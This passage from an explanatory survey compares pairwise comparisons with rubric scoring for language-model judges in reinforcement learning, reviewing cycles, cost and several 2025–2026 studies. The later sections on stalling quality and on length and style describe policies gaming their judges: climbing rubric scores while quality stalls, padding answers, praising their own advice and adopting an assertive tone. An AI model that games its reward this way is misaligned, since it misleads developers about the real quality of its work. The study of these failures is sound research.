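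None of these experiments compares rubric marking with pairwise judging on the same responses. The tests that favour comparisons set them against plain rating scales, and the tests of rubrics didn't include comparisons. Adding several marks might produce fewer ties than asking for one rating, but this depends on the weights. The three wifi criteria allow only seven totals, while seven yes-or-no criteria allow eight if their weights are equal and up to 128 if they aren't. A direct test would give judges the same rubric in both formats and check their choices against careful human judgements, using some pairs that differ in quality and some that differ only in style.

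### Cycles

Comparisons can also contradict one another by forming cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several responses to each prompt, Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the judges compared only how well the responses followed instructions. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of outcomes are cycles.

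*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles as a pervasive problem with language-model judges and discusses ways to reduce them by combining rankings from several judges or by using probabilities instead of just the winner of each comparison. Scores can't form a cycle, since a response with 0.8 always ranks above one with 0.5. But a rubric avoids contradictions by fixing in advance how much each quality counts, so if those weights are wrong, the ranking will be wrong even though it is consistent.

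Ranking a whole group at once also rules out cycles within that ranking, but the order of any two responses can depend partly on which others are in the group. Tripathi and colleagues asked judges to rank three responses, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two had changed. With the larger Llama judge, that order reversed in 7.1% of cases when the replaced response came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first.

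### The cost of judging

Scoring n responses takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. With four responses, that is 4 against 6. With 16, the number in each group in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the difference is much larger:

| Method | Requests for 16 responses |
|---|---|
| Rank the whole group together | 1 |
| Give each response one overall rating | 16 |
| Sort the responses with pairwise comparisons | Up to 49 |
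| Compare every pair once | 120 |
| Mark 7.5 criteria separately for each response | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 240 |

Rubric grading loses its advantage in the number of requests if the judge marks each criterion separately. Pairwise requests are still longer because each contains two responses. With 16 responses, comparing every pair once means reading 240 responses, counting repeats. That is twice as many as when the judge separately marks an average of 7.5 criteria per response.

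Sorting takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair because it infers some results from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the algorithm assumes that A beats C. This assumption fails when the judge's preferences form a cycle, and the final order may then depend on which pairs the judge saw first. Another option is to compare a selection of pairs and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* recommends this when there are hundreds of items, since comparing all the pairs would quickly become impractical.

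The extra accuracy of comparisons may not justify the extra tokens. After accounting for the tokens used, Landesberg found that comparing every pair was worse than scoring for picking the best of four responses, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A developer with a fixed budget can score more responses than they can compare, so this finding is consistent with the strong results for comparisons on separate pairs.

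Constitutional AI avoids most of this cost, since its judge compares only one pair per prompt and has finished before reinforcement learning begins.

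## What happens when a policy is trained on comparisons, rubric scores or both?

In constitutional AI, a preference model, not the judge, scores the responses the policy writes during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues' method, direct RLAIF, replaces that score with the judge's own 1–10 rating of each new response.

### Direct ratings and the ageing preference model

One experiment trained two policies to summarize Reddit posts. Both started from the same model and had the same judge, the extra-small PaLM 2. For the first policy, the judge compared pairs of existing summaries, and a preference model learned from its choices. For the second, the judge rated each summary from 1 to 10 as the policy wrote it. The rating instructions described a 1 as awful and a 10 as perfect, but didn't define quality any further. People then compared the two policies' summaries.

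| Result | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model beat baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct rating beat baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct rating beat preference model | 60% | 56% |

A 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 Elo points, and 56% is a lead of about 42.

This doesn't show that rating one response works better than comparing two, because direct rating also removed the preference model. That model approximates the judge with some error and goes out of date as the policy changes. Here it was out of date from the first step, since the pairs came from an older OpenAI dataset in which different models had often written the two summaries. Lee and colleagues suspect that removing the approximation and avoiding an out-of-date model both helped.

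The judge was also unusually bad at comparing because of its strong position bias, which can't affect ratings of single summaries. Switching to ratings would help a stronger judge less.

Two more policies would have helped to separate these effects. One could have been trained using a preference model that had learned the judge's ratings. The other could have been trained on live comparisons, made by the judge during reinforcement learning between responses the policy had just written. Neither policy in the experiment was trained with a rubric, so it provides no evidence about rubrics.

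Still, the policy trained on the small judge's ratings beat the baseline slightly more often than the policy trained on the large PaLM 2's comparisons, which won 71% of the time. The researchers didn't compare those two policies directly. On helpful dialogue, a policy trained on direct ratings beat its starting model 66% of the time. The judge was that same starting model, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger judge.

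### Drawing new criteria from comparisons

A developer can also use comparisons to improve a rubric while keeping the reward pointwise, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's premise is that rubrics mostly list what a good response contains and seldom cover what a policy will do wrong. In one example, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. A response that says so and then adds irrelevant chemistry still gets full marks.

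Their method updates the rubric for each prompt during training:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads one response from each, along with the existing rubric, and looks for differences that the rubric misses.
3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with positive weights. After merging duplicates across the eight pairs, about eight new criteria remain.
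4. GPT-4.1-mini marks each of the policy's responses on the old and new criteria, and GRPO trains on the weighted scores.

In the wifi example, a short refusal and a six-paragraph scolding both scored 1.0 because no criterion mentioned tone. Comparing the two responses could lead to a new criterion, "declines without lecturing the user", with a weight of 2. The short refusal would still score 1.0, but the scolding would score 10/12, or 0.83.

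The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted checklist and that the rubric contains some of its items with the right weights. Then:

error in the training update ≤ typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

Adding a missing criterion lowers this upper limit, but doesn't necessarily lower the error itself by the same amount. The argument also doesn't apply if the new criterion is wrong or has the wrong weight.

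Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. Each prompt had a human-written rubric, averaging about 10 criteria for the general prompts and 18 for the expert ones. AlpacaEval, one of the tests, measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. In the table, "added" means added to the human-written rubrics.

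| Reward | General rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Plain rating | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Fixed general criteria added | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
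| Criteria from single responses added | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Criteria from pairs added, initial model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Criteria from pairs added, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Human-written rubrics did better than the plain rating on all of the paper's measures. But o3-mini gave the plain ratings and GPT-4.1-mini did the rubric grading, so the two methods differed in judge as well as format.

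Criteria extracted from pairs of responses beat criteria extracted from single responses by six or seven points on AlpacaEval, but the two were about level on the held-out rubrics. This comparison is confounded too, because the single responses came from the initial model, whereas each pair included a response from the current policy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the current policy's responses, which an extractor could also read one at a time. The gains on GPQA-Diamond are small, since two points is about four of its 198 questions.

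### Comparing responses on criteria written for the pair

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison in the reward itself. Its judge is an ordinary language model with a written guide, called a meta-rubric, that explains how to choose criteria, how to weight them and which failures are unacceptable. The meta-rubric works somewhat like a constitution, except that the judge uses it to write a rubric rather than to pick a winner directly.

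For each pair, the judge first lists the differences between the responses, then writes weighted criteria that address those differences. It compares the responses on each criterion with a verdict from −2 to 2, where 0 is a tie. A program combines the verdicts:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Suppose the judge compares the short wifi refusal with the scolding one. It might choose safety, tone and concision as criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the short refusal ties on safety and wins by 2 on tone and 1 on concision, its score is (5 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.8. For requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, the system adds a fixed bonus or penalty.

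During reinforcement learning, the system picks one response from the group at random and compares the others with it, so a group of 16 needs 15 comparisons instead of 120. But each pair gets its own criteria, so scores from different pairs may not be comparable. One response might earn 0.8 for its tone and another 0.8 for its accuracy, and GRPO would treat them as equally good.

Jia and colleagues tested parts of the system on pairs with known preferred answers. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a Chinese set from the PPE collection.

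| Set-up | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Both responses visible, but no list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Pointwise scoring | 86.1% | 76.2% |

When the judge wrote its criteria before seeing the responses, the system did no better than pointwise scoring. Most of the advantage over pointwise scoring seems to come from using the pair of responses to choose the criteria. This fits the results from Rezaei and colleagues, whose judge scored responses separately but benefited from criteria drawn from comparisons.

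The researchers then trained an in-house policy with three rewards, keeping its starting point, training data and reinforcement-learning settings the same.

| Test | Preference model | Pointwise criteria | Pairwise criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
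| JudgeMark-v2 (grading creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | **68.4** | **69.4** | **71.3** |

Much of the difference comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. On the other four tests, pointwise criteria averaged 74.4, no better than the preference model's 74.6, while pairwise criteria averaged 75.6.

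The pairwise version may also have had an advantage. The researchers refined the meta-rubric by testing how often it led the judge to the human choice on about 2,000 pairs, then reused it for pointwise scoring. A meta-rubric refined for scoring single responses might have narrowed the gap. The result also comes from a single policy, and Jia and colleagues say other sizes and languages still need testing.

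The system needs a lot of compute. The judge occupied 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, longer than the policy took to write its responses.

### Ranking a group under one principle

RewardAnything, the judge that Yu and colleagues trained, is closer to constitutional AI because it applies a written principle without a rubric. It reasons about a whole group of responses before ranking them. Unlike a preference model, it applies the principle to the policy's current responses.

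The researchers trained the model from Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 ranked groups covering 150 principles. On 50 unseen principles, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, though it had an advantage as one of the four models that supplied the test's labels. A version trained on pairs taken from the same groups reached 73.2%. Models had to rank groups in the test too, which probably favoured the version trained on ranked groups.

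Yu and colleagues then used RewardAnything to train a policy, again starting from Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 safety prompts and no preference labels. They gave the judge a single principle, which was to favour refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and refusing gently, with an alternative where possible. Under this principle, the wifi response that suggested a guest password should rank above the bare refusal.

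The baseline policy was trained with the same algorithm and prompts, but on scores from Skywork, an existing preference model. The RewardAnything policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than the Skywork policy or the starting model. It still refused most unsafe ones and offered alternatives more often. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench. But Skywork was trained on general preferences, not this principle, so the experiment is better evidence that giving the judge the principle helps than that ranking responses in a group does.

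### What the experiments held fixed

Each of these experiments used the same training prompts for the policies it compared, but no experiment changed only the format.

| Comparison | Same judge? | Same judging compute? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: direct rating or preference model | Yes | No | Approximation and ageing of the preference model |
| Rezaei and colleagues: plain rating or human rubrics | No | No | Whether the judge had written criteria |
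| Rezaei and colleagues: criteria from single responses or pairs | Yes | No | Whether the extractor saw the current policy's responses |
| Jia and colleagues: pointwise or pairwise criteria | Yes | No | Whether the criteria suited the pair |
| Yu and colleagues: RewardAnything or Skywork | No | No | The principle, the reasoning and the judge's training |

Comparing the pointwise and pairwise versions of Open Rubric System comes closest to a fair test, but the pairwise judge does more work for each reward because it reads two responses and analyses their differences. A developer could spend the same budget on marking each response several times, or on a larger pointwise judge.

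### Scores that rise while quality stalls

A policy trained on a fixed rubric can keep raising its score after its responses have stopped improving. Motwani and colleagues showed this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote short fiction. The training reward climbed steadily to near its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2, fluctuated without consistent improvement. Averaged over five runs, the win rate levelled off early at between 55% and 65%.

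They blame the fixed target. A policy that has learned the easy parts of a rubric can gain more by exploiting the judge's biases than by writing better stories. Their remedy, Rubric Curriculum RL, changes the target in two ways.

A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses in a group, one criterion at a time. A response's reward on a criterion is the share of the other responses that it beats. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally, so with four criteria, the three older ones get 1/6 each.

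This policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for the fixed-rubric policy. People preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. Its writing also stayed more varied, with an entropy ratio of 0.93 against 0.73. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, the method improved on the starting model by 14.6% and outperformed training with rubrics written for each prompt.

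The win rates from GPT-5.2's judgments are less precise than they look. Each evaluation covered only 40 pairs of stories, which gives a win rate a margin of error of about 15 points. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, but this reduces only the noise in its judgments, not the uncertainty from the small number of stories. The averages over five runs are more convincing than any single win rate.

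The advantage also depended on the test. On another writing benchmark, which gives each model a score, the two policies were almost level at 80.9 and 80.3, compared with 77.0 for the starting model. Scoring may have been too coarse to detect the improvement, or the policy trained on comparisons may have learned to win them without writing better stories. The human preferences make the second explanation less likely to be complete, but they don't rule it out, because people also judged the stories by comparing them.

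This comparison doesn't separate the effect of live comparisons from that of the changing criteria. Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit because the opponents improve along with the policy. But every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. The training reward can't climb towards a maximum while quality stalls, so developers lose a warning sign that a fixed rubric would have given them. They have to test the policy against something outside the group, such as its starting model.

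### Length and style

Length is one of the easiest things for a policy to exploit, and experiments by Rezaei and colleagues show how much it can inflate results. Training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but after correction for length the win rate was 0.2 points below the starting model's. Training on the plain rating raised it by 12.2 points before the correction and lowered it by 1.3 after. Training on criteria drawn from pairs raised it by 24 or 25 points before the correction, but by only two or three after.

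Rubrics can encourage this because most criteria reward including something, and a longer response has more chances to include it. The limewater rubric doesn't deduct points for the irrelevant chemistry. Rezaei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which policies learned to praise themselves, for instance by announcing that the advice that followed was the most relevant, which often led the judge to mark the response as relevant. Some of the criteria their method added target this kind of behaviour, including one against listing too many things.

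Once a response meets every criterion in a rubric, adding another paragraph can't raise its score. Live comparisons have no such limit. Suppose the judge always favours the longer response, and the policy writes four answers of 100, 150, 200 and 250 words. If each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats, the rewards are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. When the policy has learned to write answers of 400 to 550 words, the rewards are the same, so training still pushes it to write more.

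There is little direct evidence on how live comparisons change a policy's style. Jia and colleagues report that their pairwise policy took clearer stances and expressed more emotion than the one trained on a preference model, which sounded more neutral. They present this as a possible breakthrough, but the evidence is a few selected examples, and the policy's score for emotional understanding fell by a point. Tripathi and colleagues had found that an assertive rewrite could sway judges much more often in comparisons than in ratings. Training on live comparisons could therefore reward an assertive tone even if the policy's answers didn't improve. The judge in Open Rubric System was newer than the ones they tested and compared responses one criterion at a time, which may have made it harder to sway.

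Developers can reduce a judge's preference for longer answers by specifying how to weigh length against accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested this on pairs containing a correct, concise answer and a wrong but detailed one. Their judge, RewardAnything, picked the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle mentioned only correctness, and 81.6% when it allowed length to break ties. It did noticeably worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. Asking for answers that were "accurate and detailed" could be worse than the vague instruction to prefer good responses, because it didn't specify which quality mattered more.
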